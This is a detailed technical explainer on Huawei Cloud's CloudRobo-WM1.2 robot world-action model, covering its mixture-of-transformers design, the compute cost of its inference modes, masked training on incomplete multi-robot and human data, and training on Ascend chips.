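Zhidongxi reports that the action expert uses an "MOT" architecture, which in this field stands for *mixture of transformers*. A transformer is a network whose layers alternate between *attention*, in which each token gathers information from other tokens, and a *feed-forward* network, which transforms each token separately. A mixture of transformers uses separate weights for scene tokens and action tokens but applies attention to all of them together.

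In symbols, let $x_i$ be token $i$, and let $n$ be the network it belongs to, either the backbone or the expert. That network's own matrices turn the token into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$:

$$q_i = Q_n x_i, \qquad k_i = K_n x_i, \qquad v_i = V_n x_i$$

The query of one token and the key of another together determine how much information passes between them. With $d$ as the length of these lists of numbers, token $i$ receives

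$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

The sums run over the tokens of both networks. Suppose an action token can attend to only two image patches, one showing the cup and one showing bare bench, and the scaled products $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ are 2 and 0 respectively. The weights $\alpha$ are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the action token receives mostly information about the cup. The expert's own feed-forward network processes the result, and the next layer repeats the procedure.

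An attention mask can block some of these connections, as it does in GigaWorld-Policy, where the predicted frames cannot influence the actions. The coverage does not mention whether WM1.2 has such a mask, which matters because without one, the prediction could improve or worsen the robot's actions.

The research group OpenMOSS has released models of both types. *EasyWAM-MoT-Wan22*, a mixture of transformers, has separate video and action networks that interact through attention, much as Expert Action appears to. *EasyWAM-Unified-Wan22* puts video, action and robot-state tokens through a single network, which is closer to World Action. Both use the video generator Wan2.2 and the same test protocol. On LIBERO, the single network succeeded in 99.0 per cent of attempts and the mixture of transformers in 97.4. This fits Huawei Cloud's description of the backbone path as more precise, but the gap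 is small, and scores this close to the maximum are poor predictors of performance on harder tasks.

Separate networks are useful mainly because they can differ in size. Phoenix reports that developers can choose the dimensions of WM1.2's action expert, which makes post-training more efficient. Published designs suggest that an expert's width is easier to change than its depth or attention dimensions. The comparison model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) uses an image generator with 4 billion parameters as its backbone and adds an action expert with 0.64 billion. The expert's layers are only 1,024 numbers wide, but it has as many layers as the backbone and the same attention dimensions, so that action tokens can join the backbone's attention in every layer.

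GigaWorld-Policy-0.5, from Ye and colleagues at GigaAI, follows the same pattern. It has 30 layers, with a width of 3,072 for images and 1,024 for actions. Both networks use 24 attention heads of width 128, for a combined width of 3,072. In a plain transformer layer of width $w$ with these heads, the four attention matrices contain about $4 \times 3072\,w$ weights, and a feed-forward network with the usual fourfold expansion contains $8w^2$. Such a layer has about 113 million weights at a width of 3,072, 21 million at 1,024, and 8 million at 512.

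A smaller expert needs less memory and computation during post-training. But a narrower expert has weight matrices of a different shape, so a developer could not load Huawei Cloud's trained weights into it directly and would have to retrain much of it. The coverage gives neither the range of possible sizes nor the effect of size on the success rate.

Separate networks can also run on different schedules. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) notes that separate streams for observations and actions allow efficient parallel processing. In AHA-WAM, an example given in *ZimaBlue* (2026), the video network plans at a low frequency, while the action network runs at a high frequency and reuses the video network's output. The coverage does not indicate whether WM1.2 can reuse one run of its backbone for several action chunks.

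### From action chunk to motors

Motors can't follow the action chunk directly. *EgoWAM* (2026) describes one way to convert it into commands for the robot. Its model predicts a position, an orientation and a gripper opening for each hand, or 14 numbers for two arms. Software then resamples the chunk to the robot's control rate. For example, if the model produces 20 positions a second and the arm accepts 100 commands a second, the software inserts four intermediate positions between each consecutive pair.

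A controller converts these hand positions into joint movements by *inverse kinematics*. For a small movement, the relation is

$$\Delta x = J(q)\,\Delta q$$

where $\Delta x$ is the desired movement of the hand, $\Delta q$ the change in the joint angles $q$, and $J$ a matrix that depends on the arm's geometry and current pose. The controller solves this equation for $\Delta q$, and does so again as the arm moves. EgoWAM also uses a *receding horizon*, in which a new chunk replaces the old one before the robot has finished it. If the forearm moves aside and the cup turns out to be two centimetres from its expected position, the next chunk can correct the reach.

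WM1.2 needs a comparable last step on any robot whose motors do not accept its output directly. This step may well differ from robot to robot, and the launch coverage does not describe it.

### The four inference modes

DualAct determines which network generates the actions. A second setting determines what the model outputs. In *Joint* mode, it outputs the predicted scene and the actions, and in *Action-only* mode, only the actions. TMTPost reports that, by Huawei Cloud's count, one run takes between 3.99 and 43.71 trillion operations, depending on the mode.

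| Mode | Actions come from | Output | Trillion operations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint + World Action | Backbone | Predicted scene and actions | 43.71 |
| Joint + Expert Action | Action expert | Predicted scene and actions | Not given |
| Action-only + World Action | Backbone | Actions | Not given |
| Action-only + Expert Action | Action expert | Actions | 3.99 |

TMTPost gives the figures in "TFLOPS", which normally means trillions of floating-point operations per second, a measure of processor speed. But it describes them as the amount of computation for a single inference, so the time an inference takes cannot be calculated from them without knowing the processor.

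To convert them into a required speed, one also needs to know how often the model runs. If one run takes $C$ operations, the robot executes $f$ actions per second, and it carries out $h$ actions before the next run, the average computing speed it needs is

$$S = \frac{C f}{h}$$

If the robot takes 20 actions per second and each run of the model produces 16, the model runs every 0.8 seconds. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Huawei Cloud; 16 is the chunk length of *InstinctWAM (RoboTwin 2.0)*, a small model with published dimensions. At this rate, the mode that uses the most compute needs 43.71 / 0.8 = 54.6 trillion operations per second, and the one that uses the least needs 3.99 / 0.8 = 5.0 trillion. If the robot replans after eight actions, both figures double.

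Processors rarely reach their advertised maximum speed. If a chip runs at 30 per cent of that speed, the first case requires one rated at about 182 trillion operations per second, and the second requires one rated at about 17 trillion.

The average also leaves out the delay before each chunk. On a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, each run takes 0.44 seconds in the mode that needs the most computation and 0.04 seconds in the mode that needs the least. If the cup slips just after the camera takes a picture, the robot cannot respond until a later run, so the longer delay could matter even though the processor keeps up on average.

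Cutting the number of operations by a factor of eleven may not make a run eleven times faster, because the processor also has to fetch the weights from memory and some steps must wait for others to finish. This waiting was the main source of delay in DreamZero.

### Where the operations go

A rough count based on InstinctWAM's dimensions suggests why the modes need such different amounts of computation. Its video network has about 849 million parameters and its action expert about 139 million. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. This illustration assumes 500 tokens for the present scene, 500 for the future and 16 for the actions, with ten steps to turn noise into a finished output. The video network processes the present scene once and stores the result.

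That first pass costs 2 × 849 million × 500, or about 0.85 trillion operations. Generating the actions then adds 0.04 trillion with the expert or 0.27 trillion with the video network. Generating the future adds about 8.5 trillion, because the large network has to process 500 more tokens ten times. The totals for four modes like those of WM1.2 would be:

- 0.9 trillion for actions alone from the expert
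- 1.1 trillion for actions alone from the large network
- 9.4 trillion for the future plus actions from the expert
- 9.6 trillion for the future plus actions from the large network

The most demanding mode needs about eleven times as much computation as the least demanding, as in Huawei Cloud's figures, but this ratio depends on the chosen token counts. It is more useful to group the modes by whether they predict the future scene, which takes nearly all the extra computation. The choice between backbone and expert makes little difference to the total.

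WM1.2 may follow a different pattern, because "Action-only" describes what the model outputs and not necessarily what it computes. The backbone may still have to generate a prediction of the future to produce its actions, then discard it. If so, Action-only with World Action would need nearly as much computation as the most demanding mode. The two figures missing from the table would help show whether the robot acts with or without a prediction. In other models, this has sometimes mattered a great deal under unfamiliar conditions.

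TMTPost suggests using Joint with World Action during development, because the predicted scene makes the model easier to interpret, and Action-only with Expert Action after deployment. Switching modes saves computation but makes the checks done during development less useful. A developer who watches the predicted cup pass safely to the right of the bottle has checked the backbone's plan, but the deployed robot follows actions from a different network and produces no prediction to inspect. The developer would have to test the deployed mode separately.

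### Size, delay and tests of the parts

Neither the launch coverage nor Le Fil Robotique's summary of the release documentation gives the model's parameter count, the video generator it may have started from, its chunk length or a measured delay on any processor. These details can't be worked out from the operation counts. By the same rule of two operations per parameter and token, 3.99 trillion operations could mean 5 billion parameters and about 400 tokens, or 2 billion parameters and about 1,000 tokens.

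Readers should at least be able to estimate how many weights the model has from the file sizes on GitCode. Le Fil Robotique reports that the release contains three checkpoints in BF16, a number format that takes two bytes per weight, so a 10-gigabyte file would hold about 5 billion weights. The summary doesn't cover how the three checkpoints differ.

The coverage also doesn't include an *ablation*, a test in which developers remove one part of a model and measure the effect. For PPA, Huawei Cloud could train one copy without depth and point clouds and another without future prediction, then compare both with the full model when an object is hidden or the camera has moved. In Fast-WAM, Yuan and colleagues made such a comparison for video prediction.

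*EWAM* (2026) reports another kind of test, which inserts features from a different future into a finished model and measures how its actions change. In the bottle example, a researcher could insert features from a future in which the cup passes on the left. If the arm still swings to the right, the prediction has little influence on its movement.

The coverage also gives no success rates for WM1.2 on real robots. Li and colleagues compared LingBot-VA with π0.5 on six real tasks, including making breakfast and folding trousers, and pretrained LingBot-VA on 16,000 hours of data. The account of LingBot-VA above wrongly attributes both the comparison and the data to CloudRobo-WM1.2. Wang reports that Liu Liu of Huawei Cloud put the figure for WM1.2 at about 27,500 hours.

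The most useful missing result for DualAct is the success rate of each mode on the same tasks. Huawei Cloud recommends the backbone for precision and the expert for speed, but has quantified only the computation required. A factory choosing the mode that needs the least computation would save almost 40 trillion operations per run without knowing how much more often the robot might fail.

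## Training on incomplete data from different bodies

Recording robots at work costs 500 to 2,000 yuan an hour, according to TMTPost. Liu Liu put CloudRobo-WM1.2's training data at roughly 27,500 hours, which would have cost between 14 and 55 million yuan if it all came from robots. Because of this cost, developers combine recordings from many robots with videos of people. But many of these recordings lack information that the training needs, and the same list of numbers can mean different movements on different robots.

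### Missing labels

According to Phoenix, Huawei Cloud organises the training around whatever valid information a recording contains. Its framework accepts recordings that lack action labels, depth or some of the camera views, and recordings in which some of the action numbers are invalid. A developer who discarded every incomplete recording would lose much of the cheap data. Zhidongxi reports that Wu Xiaodong said the model should be able to learn from both low-quality and high-quality data.

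The usual way to do this is a *masked loss*, which counts an error only where the recording has something to compare the prediction with. Let $e_{ik}$ be the prediction error for recording $i$ and data type $k$, such as depth or actions. The mask $m_{ik}$ is 1 if the recording contains that type and 0 if it does not, and $\lambda_k$ is the type's weight, as before:

$$L = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{\sum_i m_{ik}\,e_{ik}}{\sum_i m_{ik}}$$

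The fraction is the average error over the recordings that contain the type. If none of them does, the software skips that term. Here is an example with three recordings and invented errors:

| Recording | Colour video | Depth | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully labelled robot episode | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Human video without actions or depth | 0.30 | – | – |
| Robot episode without depth | 0.25 | – | 0.50 |
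| Average over available data | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

With weights of 1 for colour, 0.5 for depth and 2 for actions, the loss is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.90 = 1.30. Each of the three recordings contributes to the loss through the types of data it contains.

If the software instead stored the missing actions as zeros and trained on them, the network would learn to keep still in scenes where the human video shows a person reaching for a cup.

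The denominator also affects how much each type of error counts. If the software divided every sum by the total number of recordings, the average action error in the example would drop from 0.45 to 0.30. If nine out of ten recordings were human videos, action errors would have only a tenth of their intended weight.

Missing inputs need a mask as well. *ZimaBlue*, a WAM from Joy Future Academy, arranges each recording as a stack of three camera views and fills absent views with padding. It excludes the padding from both the loss and the network's attention, because the network could otherwise learn to treat an empty view as a sign that the recording shows a person. In *Ego4WAM* (2026), only the action branch receives the robot's joint readings, so a human video without them still has every input the video branch needs.

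This general technique is common, but the launch reports do not confirm Huawei Cloud's own version, which may differ. *Ego4WAM* and *Action Images* (2026) both train on video without actions through scene prediction alone. *Action Images* represents robot actions as additional video.

A mask doesn't supply the missing labels, so the human video in the example trains only the scene prediction. That training can improve the robot's movements only if the part of the model that generates actions draws on the part that predicts video.

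*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that connection matters. On RoboTwin 2.0, its model succeeded in 92.4 per cent of attempts when the action network could read the video network, 87.6 per cent when only the video network could read the action network, and 87.4 per cent when neither could read the other. The video network's prior knowledge came from a general video generator, not from human recordings made for robotics, but knowledge from such recordings would have to reach the action network through the same connection.

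Masks also don't catch wrong labels. If a robot logs its joint angles a tenth of a second late, the software treats them as valid, and the network learns to move slightly late.

### The same numbers on different robots

A robot arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers per action, while one with seven joints and a gripper needs eight. The simplest way to make the lists the same length is to add a zero to the end of the shorter one. The seventh number then controls the gripper on the six-joint arm and the last wrist joint on the seven-joint arm. A value of 0.5 might half-close the gripper or turn the wrist joint by half a radian, about 29 degrees.

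A network that cannot identify the arm it is controlling learns a mixture of both meanings and may send a wrist angle to a gripper. The camera image is sometimes enough to identify the arm, but a close-up from a wrist camera may show little more than the cup.

Numbers in matching positions can also cause problems, because the same value can represent different movements on different robots. Turning a joint by ten degrees moves a hand about 9 centimetres if it is half a metre from the joint, and about 14 if it is 80 centimetres away. One dataset may store target angles while another stores changes in angle, and manufacturers may count rotation in opposite directions.

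Another option is to concatenate the lists, so that each robot has its own block. The two arms then need fifteen numbers in total and no longer clash, but the format doesn't indicate that "close the gripper" is the same operation in both blocks. Apart from what the shared layers pick up, the network has to learn each gripper's output from that robot's recordings alone. The list also grows with every new robot.

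Zhidongxi reports that Wu rejected simply concatenating the dimensions, saying this loses what is particular to each body. TMTPost writes that merging data from different robots directly as numbers can cut the success rate from 98 to 18 per cent. It names no study, robot or task, and doesn't specify whether the data was merged by padding or concatenation, so the figures are weak evidence about either method.

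Several published models instead arrange the numbers by meaning. *ZimaBlue* uses a list of 100 slots with fixed meanings for the pose of each hand, the grippers, the joints of each arm, the torso, a mobile base and the fingers. Each robot fills only the slots for the parts it has, and a mask removes the rest from the loss. The single arm in the DROID dataset fills 17 slots, with nine for the position and rotation of its hand, one for the gripper and seven for its joints. Wang and colleagues use 80 slots in the same way. Their map for each dataset puts every number in its slot and retrieves it when the robot has to move.

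Fixed slots are not enough if the robots measure positions from different origins. ZimaBlue's developers therefore describe each hand movement relative to the hand's own pose at the start of the action chunk. If the hand starts at position $p_0$ with rotation $R_0$ and should later be at $p_h$, the slot receives

$$\Delta p_h = R_0^{-1}(p_h - p_0)$$

Suppose two robots each push a cup 10 centimetres in the direction the hand is pointing. In the first robot's coordinates, the hand moves from (0.40, 0.10, 0.30) to (0.50, 0.10, 0.30), in metres. The second robot stands at a right angle to the first, and its hand moves from (−0.20, 0.65, 1.05) to (−0.20, 0.75, 1.05). The positions don't match, but after the conversion both movements are (0.10, 0, 0), so a recording of one push is useful for learning the other.

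This works for hand positions but not for joint angles. The model stores joint angles as changes from the start of the chunk, but the same change moves a long arm further than a short one.

### Robot and human movement in WM1.2

WM1.2 represents robot movement with 96 numbers and human movement with 168. According to TMTPost, both sets keep their original physical meaning, and Huawei Cloud does not squeeze them into a single numerical space. *Embodiment conditioning* tells the shared model which body it is dealing with. In the notation used earlier, with $b$ for the body, the distribution becomes

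$$p(o', a \mid o, \ell, b)$$

In the two-arm example, $b$ specifies whether the seventh number is a gripper opening or a wrist angle, so the network can distinguish the two.

The launch reports don't explain how lists of 96 and 168 numbers enter the same network. One established method gives each body a small encoder, which converts its list into tokens of a common width, and a small decoder, which converts the network's output back. *ZimaBlue* adds such encoders and decoders when it adapts the model to the simulated robots of three benchmarks. If the common width were 1,024, a single-layer encoder would need about 98,000 weights for the robot list and 172,000 for the human one. Nearly all of the model's weights would then be shared, and could be trained on both robot and human data.

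Few robots have 96 separate controls, so the 96 dimensions are probably slots of which each robot uses only some, like the 100 in ZimaBlue. That would fit Phoenix's description of a common "action translator" for single-arm, two-armed and wheeled robots. If the dimensions do work this way, robots would share one numerical space, and only the human movements would have a separate one.

The 168 human dimensions imply that at least some of the recordings include measured or estimated body movements, since an ordinary kitchen video has no such data. These recordings can train the model to predict movements as well as scenes. Zhidongxi reports that Huawei Cloud trains on human and robot movements together so that robots can reuse human experience.

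However, some of that experience has no direct equivalent. A person can turn a cup in one hand without letting go, using five fingers, while a two-fingered gripper would have to put it down and grasp it again. Embodiment conditioning lets the network distinguish the bodies, but the network still has to learn from the data what each one can do. The launch reports describe no ablation measuring how much the human movement data helps.

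### Results from other mixed datasets

Two published experiments show what mixed data can contribute. *ZimaBlue* describes four versions of a model, all starting from the video generator Wan2.2. The version with the most data first learned to predict video, mainly from first-person recordings of people. It then learned video and actions together from about 6,000 hours of recordings from several types of robot. The other versions skipped some or all of these two stages. In the final stage, every version trained on DROID, about 300 hours of recordings from a Franka arm.

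The developers then tested a Franka arm on twelve tasks that were not in the training data, with ten trials of each. Four of the tasks were done under altered conditions, such as glare, flashing lights, an unfamiliar tablecloth or distracting objects. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Data before the final stage | Ordinary conditions | Altered conditions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
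| None | 46.7 | 15.0 | 36.1 |
| 6,000 hours from several robots | 57.9 | 22.5 | 46.1 |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of video | 82.9 | 35.0 | 66.9 |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of video | 87.9 | 57.5 | 77.8 |

The overall rise from 36.1 to 77.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The individual steps are less certain. For example, doubling the amount of video raised the success rate in altered conditions by 22.5 points, but with 40 trials per version that is only nine more successes.

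The evidence that sharing data between robots helps is weaker than it looks in the table. With the 6,000 hours of robot data, the arm's successes rose from 0 to 9 out of 10 at closing a microwave and from 6 to 9 at opening an air fryer. These two tasks account for the entire ten-point rise in the average across twelve equally weighted tasks, because the gains and losses on the other ten cancel out. Some of the 6,000 hours came from Franka arms, so the rise isn't due only to data from other bodies.

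Video made the larger difference. π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, averaged 54.4 per cent on the same tasks. ZimaBlue scored lower than π0.5 when trained on robot data alone, but much higher after the video training. The versions with more data also went through additional training stages, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. Much of the human video is also proprietary, so the result is hard for outsiders to reproduce.

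Training on 120,000 hours of general video did not prepare the model for every kind of change. On LIBERO-Plus, the simulated benchmark with altered scenes, it succeeded in 58.1 per cent of attempts when the camera had moved. After training on a modest amount of data from LIBERO-Plus's own altered scenes, it succeeded in 95.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues varied the mixture of pretraining data while keeping the total at 600 hours. One version of their model trained entirely on robot recordings from the RoboCOIN collection. Two others trained on 250 hours of those recordings and 350 hours of first-person human video from EgoDex, one starting with the video and the other using both together. A fourth had no such pretraining. The team then trained all four on RoboTwin 2.0 tasks in plain scenes and tested them in plain scenes and in scenes with random changes.

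Pretraining helped modestly in plain scenes and much more in changed ones. The version trained only on robot data did best in plain scenes, but both versions trained on a mix of robot data and human video did better in changed scenes, even though they used less than half as much robot data. The order of training hardly mattered. It seems that robot data improves control in familiar conditions and human video helps the model perform in new surroundings.

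The study tested only one ratio of human to robot data, on two-armed robots in a simulator, so the best mixture for a real factory may be quite different. Outsiders can repeat part of the work because the team has published the pretrained weights, including OpenWAM's *pretrain_robot_only* and *pretrain_two_stage_robot*.

τ0-WM, the WAM with an added action-driven simulator, relied far more on robot data than ZimaBlue, which used roughly twenty hours of video for every hour of robot data with actions. τ0-WM's pretraining data consist of 17,800 hours of remote-controlled robot work (about 65 per cent of the total), 6,500 hours from handheld grippers that people use to record manipulation without a robot, and 3,000 hours of first-person human video. Masks for each type of data let the model train on all three. The dataset's composition alone doesn't show how much each type contributes.

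### What Huawei Cloud has disclosed about its data

WM1.2's 27,500 hours of data are almost the same as τ0-WM's 27,300, but it is hard to conclude much from the total without a breakdown. The OpenWAM results suggest that a model trained mostly on robot recordings would have good control in familiar scenes, while one trained mostly on human video would be less precise but perform better in new surroundings. Neither the launch reports in Zhidongxi and Phoenix nor Le Fil Robotique's summary of the release documentation gives the proportions or names any dataset. It is also unclear how many hours include actions, depth or several camera views, so nobody outside the company can tell how much missing data the masked training has to handle.

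The same reports don't cover the licences of the training data. Huawei Cloud's licence applies to the files it released and doesn't state the terms on which the company obtained the recordings. Public robot datasets can restrict commercial use, and videos of people at home or at work raise questions of consent. A manufacturer that wants to build a product on WM1.2 would have to ask Huawei Cloud about both the data licences and consent.

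These reports also do not include a test on a robot body that was absent from training. Huawei Cloud says its platform can connect a new robot within hours and reuse a model's abilities across robots, according to Zhidongxi. Connecting a robot means that its cameras and motors can exchange data with the model. It does not establish that the arm can then put the cup on the tray, and the reports give no success rate for that.

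ZimaBlue's result also leaves that question open for WAMs in general. Its tasks were new, but every training stage of the fullest version included recordings from the same type of arm. For a proper test, Huawei Cloud would have to exclude one robot from all earlier training, then post-train the model on, say, 50 demonstrations from that robot. It would also have to post-train a second copy, pretrained without data from any other robot, on the same 50. The difference in success rate would show how much the data from other bodies had helped.

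A harder test would allow no demonstrations. WM1.2's success would then depend on how it identifies a body. If it uses a learned label for each robot, a new arm has no label until post-training creates one. If it instead receives a description of the arm, such as the number of joints and the distances between them, it could attempt the movement without post-training.

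## What "Ascend-native" means

Reports of the launch explained "Ascend-native" in different ways. East Money wrote that Huawei Cloud had trained the model on Ascend, while TechNode wrote that the company had built it for the Ascend platform. Le Fil Robotique, summarising the notice of 12 November, wrote that the model was designed to run on Ascend chips. These are separate claims, because a model can be trained on Nvidia chips and run on Ascend, or the reverse.

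| Possible meaning | What is known about WM1.2 |
|---|---|
| It runs on Ascend | The release includes inference code and a software package for Ascend |
| Developers can post-train it on Ascend | The release includes post-training code |
| Huawei Cloud pretrained it on Ascend | The documentation names a cluster of Ascend 910C chips, but the number of chips, the training time and the starting weights are unknown |
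| It needs Ascend | Nothing published shows this, and no test on Nvidia hardware is known |

The details of the release come second-hand from Le Fil Robotique's summary. Anyone who rents an Ascend server can check the first two meanings by running the files. The pretraining claim is much harder to check because finished weights contain no record of which chips trained them. Training logs and the full training code would help, but Huawei Cloud shares the full code only with core partners.

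Even "pretrained on Ascend" may not mean all of WM1.2's training ran on Ascend chips. If WM1.2 started from an already trained video generator, as LingBot-VA and ZimaBlue did, the 910C cluster ran only the later part of its training, and the earlier part may have run on other chips.

### The software between model and chip

Recent Nvidia chips also support BF16, the format of the three checkpoints, so any dependence on Ascend would come mainly from the software. Most robot models are written in PyTorch, a framework in which developers describe a network as a series of operations, such as matrix multiplications. On Nvidia hardware, PyTorch passes these operations to CUDA. On Ascend, an extension called torch_npu passes them to CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, which has its own optimised version of each operation.

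*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system for language models that was tested on both Nvidia-style graphics processors and Ascend chips. The Ascend version kept the same training method but added torch_npu and Huawei's MindSpeed library, and replaced the widely used FlashAttention with a Huawei operation for the same calculation.

A developer could probably adapt WM1.2's inference code to Nvidia hardware in a similar way. The work would be harder if Huawei Cloud wrote special operations for the model, as TMTPost's mention of jointly optimised "core operators" suggests. To check the result, the developer could give both versions the same camera images and starting noise, then compare the action chunks. Small differences from rounding are normal, but the success rates should match.

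The packaging is more closely tied to Huawei. Le Fil Robotique reports that the release includes a Docker image (a bundle of preinstalled software) for ModelArts, Huawei Cloud's service for training and running AI models. The image is built for Linux machines with Ascend chips and ARM64 processors. Most Nvidia servers have x86 processors, so their owners would have to assemble the software themselves.

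### Why long video is hard to train on

Zhidongxi's report of the launch lists three techniques that Huawei Cloud uses for long video: context parallelism, parameter sharding and activation recomputation. It doesn't explain them or give Huawei Cloud's settings, but a rough calculation shows what each is for.

A video model first compresses its input. A common scheme turns each patch of 16 × 16 pixels into one token and, after the first frame, merges every four frames into one. A clip with $T$ frames of $H \times W$ pixels then has this many tokens:

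$$N = \left(1 + \frac{T-1}{4}\right)\frac{H}{16}\,\frac{W}{16}$$

Nvidia's world model Cosmos-Predict2.5 generates clips of about 5.8 seconds, according to the CANN project's guide to running it on Ascend. That is 93 frames at 16 frames a second. At 512 × 512 pixels, a clip has 24 × 32 × 32 = 24,576 tokens, so a robot with three cameras produces 73,728.

In attention, every token can draw on every other, so the computation grows with the square of $N$. One camera gives about 604 million pairs of tokens, and three give about 5.4 billion. Storing one two-byte number per pair would take 1.2 gigabytes for one camera, or 29 gigabytes for a layer with 24 attention heads. FlashAttention and its Ascend counterpart avoid this storage by processing the pairs in small blocks, but they still have to do the arithmetic. In a plain transformer of width $w$, attention takes $N/(6w)$ times as many operations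 as the rest of the layer. For a width of 3,072, that is 1.3 times with one camera and 4 times with three.

Memory is the other constraint. WM1.2's dimensions are undisclosed, but a plain transformer with 30 layers of this width would have about 3.4 billion weights. In a common training setup, each weight takes up 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. That makes 54 gigabytes. Training also has to keep every layer's intermediate results, called activations, until it has computed the gradients. These take roughly 34 bytes for each of a token's 3,072 numbers in each layer, which adds 231 gigabytes for the three-camera clip.

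*Parameter sharding* spreads the weights, gradients and other training data across several processors. Just before a layer runs, each processor collects the weights it is missing for that layer, and it deletes them afterwards. With eight processors, the 54 gigabytes become about 7 on each, but the processors have to exchange data constantly.

Sharding does not split the activations, so *context parallelism* does this by dividing the clip's 73,728 tokens among the eight processors, with 9,216 on each. A token showing the cup may need information from a frame on another processor, so the processors exchange keys and values during attention.

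*Activation recomputation* saves memory by keeping only the input to each layer and calculating the other activations again when the software needs them. Repeating the forward run this way adds about a third to the computation, because computing the gradients takes about twice as much computation as the forward run.

The memory needed on each processor, in gigabytes, falls as follows.

| Setup | Weights and related data | Activations | Total |
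|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 54 | 231 | 285 |
| Sharding across eight | 7 | 231 | 238 |
| Sharding and context parallelism | 7 | 29 | 36 |
| The same, with recomputation | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, split between two dies in one package, so the first two setups would not fit. The figures leave out temporary storage, which can be considerable. Running a finished model takes far less memory than training it, but TMTPost, which does not name the model, reports that generating one future clip still takes almost 20 gigabytes.

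None of these techniques is specific to Ascend. *SyncWorld* describes a robot world model trained on 32 Nvidia H100 chips with the same kind of sharding, although that model started from an existing one and predicts only 16 frames at a time. Ascend's developers have made sharding work with the video generator Wan2.2 and reduced the generator's memory use by loading its weights in BF16. Huawei Cloud's use of these techniques shows that it can handle long video on its own chips, but not how efficiently.

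### How large was the training run?

TMTPost calls the training of WM1.2 the most demanding public test that Chinese computing power has faced. Whether that is true depends on the size of the run, which Huawei Cloud has not disclosed. For a model with $P$ weights that processes $D$ tokens in clips of $N$ tokens, the number of operations is roughly

$$C = 6PD\left(1 + \frac{N}{6w}\right)$$

If all 27,500 hours of data were single-camera video at the resolution and frame rate used above, they would contain about 420 billion tokens. One pass through them with the 3.4-billion-weight model would take about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. At 30 per cent of the 910C's peak speed of roughly 750 trillion operations per second, one chip would need about 1,000 days, and 64 chips about 16 days. Recomputation would add a third to these times.

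The real run may have been ten or more times larger if it used several cameras, several passes over the data or a bigger network. "A 910C cluster" could still mean anything from a few dozen chips to thousands. A run on 64 chips would be an achievement in software, but a much weaker test of the hardware than a run on thousands. By 2025, Huawei had already trained a 135-billion-parameter language model on 8,192 Ascend chips, so large-scale pretraining on Ascend was not new.

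### Earlier robot models on Ascend

TMTPost also writes that the complete training of top world models had previously worked only on Nvidia's CUDA and Google's TPU chips. Later in the article, it makes the weaker claim that "almost all" of the training and inference ran on those two platforms. Developers had already been training robot policies and world models on Ascend for some time, though mostly by adapting existing models.

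In September 2025, Huanqiu (环球网) reported that Huawei's Ascend cloud supported the training of several well-known policies, including OpenVLA and OpenPI, the code base for Physical Intelligence's models. CANN's *LeRobot 框架具身 VLA 模型昇腾训推实践* is a guide to training π0.5 on the simulated LIBERO tasks with Ascend A2, the generation before the 910C. The recommended run uses only two processes and trains an existing model on demonstrations of new tasks.

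The guide shows the work involved in moving a robot model to Ascend. Its developers locked the versions of PyTorch, torch_npu, CANN and the robot-learning framework LeRobot, because later updates could break the setup. On ARM machines, users have to build a video-reading library from source code. The developers also replaced the attention operation and combined several smaller ones. The biggest speedup came from a setting that, judging by its name, switches off recomputation in part of the network. This makes sense for a short run with memory to spare, but long video may need the recomputation.

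Another example in the CANN project, available by June 2026, is closer to WM1.2. It trains a world model on recordings from AgiBot robots, starting from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan2.1. Users have to download the starting weights and the data themselves. The contributor reports having tested the code but includes no trained weights or results, so the example shows how to train the model but provides little evidence of its quality.

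Ascend's developers have adapted larger world models too. Ascend's *Cosmos-Predict2 for PyTorch* lists training and inference for the 2-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Nvidia's world model. So far only the developers have checked these adaptations, and the list marks none as formally tested. Ascend's *Wan2.2模型微调实践* explains how to fine-tune Wan2.2 on eight or more Ascend chips.

Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, is a much smaller job than pretraining. The Wan2.2 guide uses roughly 270 hours of video, about a hundredth of the amount Huawei Cloud reports for WM1.2. Pretraining may occupy a cluster for weeks, during which chips fail, connections slow down and small rounding errors can make training unstable. A two-process run of π0.5 hardly tests whether Ascend can handle these problems. *MindSpeed MM*, Huawei's software for training image and video models on Ascend, supports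 pretraining, but that doesn't show that it has been used to pretrain a leading world model.

These examples show that WM1.2 was not the first world model trained on Ascend, but they don't disprove the narrower claim about the *complete* training of *top* models. Confirming that claim would require defining "top" and finding out which chips trained the rest of the 59 Chinese world models that TMTPost counts. The claim would be false for WM1.2 itself if Huawei Cloud started from a video generator trained on Nvidia hardware.

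### The 2.78-fold speed-up

According to Zhidongxi, Huawei Cloud says version 0.4 of RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework, achieves up to 2.78 times the throughput on Ascend. In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trying a task and receiving a reward when it succeeds. The software has to run a simulator, compute the robot's actions and update the weights, and a delay in any of these can hold up the others. Wu Xiaodong said Huawei Cloud had worked on RLinf with Yu Chao's team at Tsinghua University and had made inference and training two to three times faster.

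Zhidongxi gives no baseline, but the most likely one is an earlier version of RLinf on Ascend. According to RLinf's *Release Notes*, version 0.3 introduced support for running the whole framework on Ascend, along with support for AMD's chips, and a first working version usually leaves much room for improvement. If that earlier version completed 100 training attempts an hour, version 0.4 would complete up to 278. An Nvidia system might complete 200 or 500, so the figure doesn't show whether Ascend is faster or slower than Nvidia.

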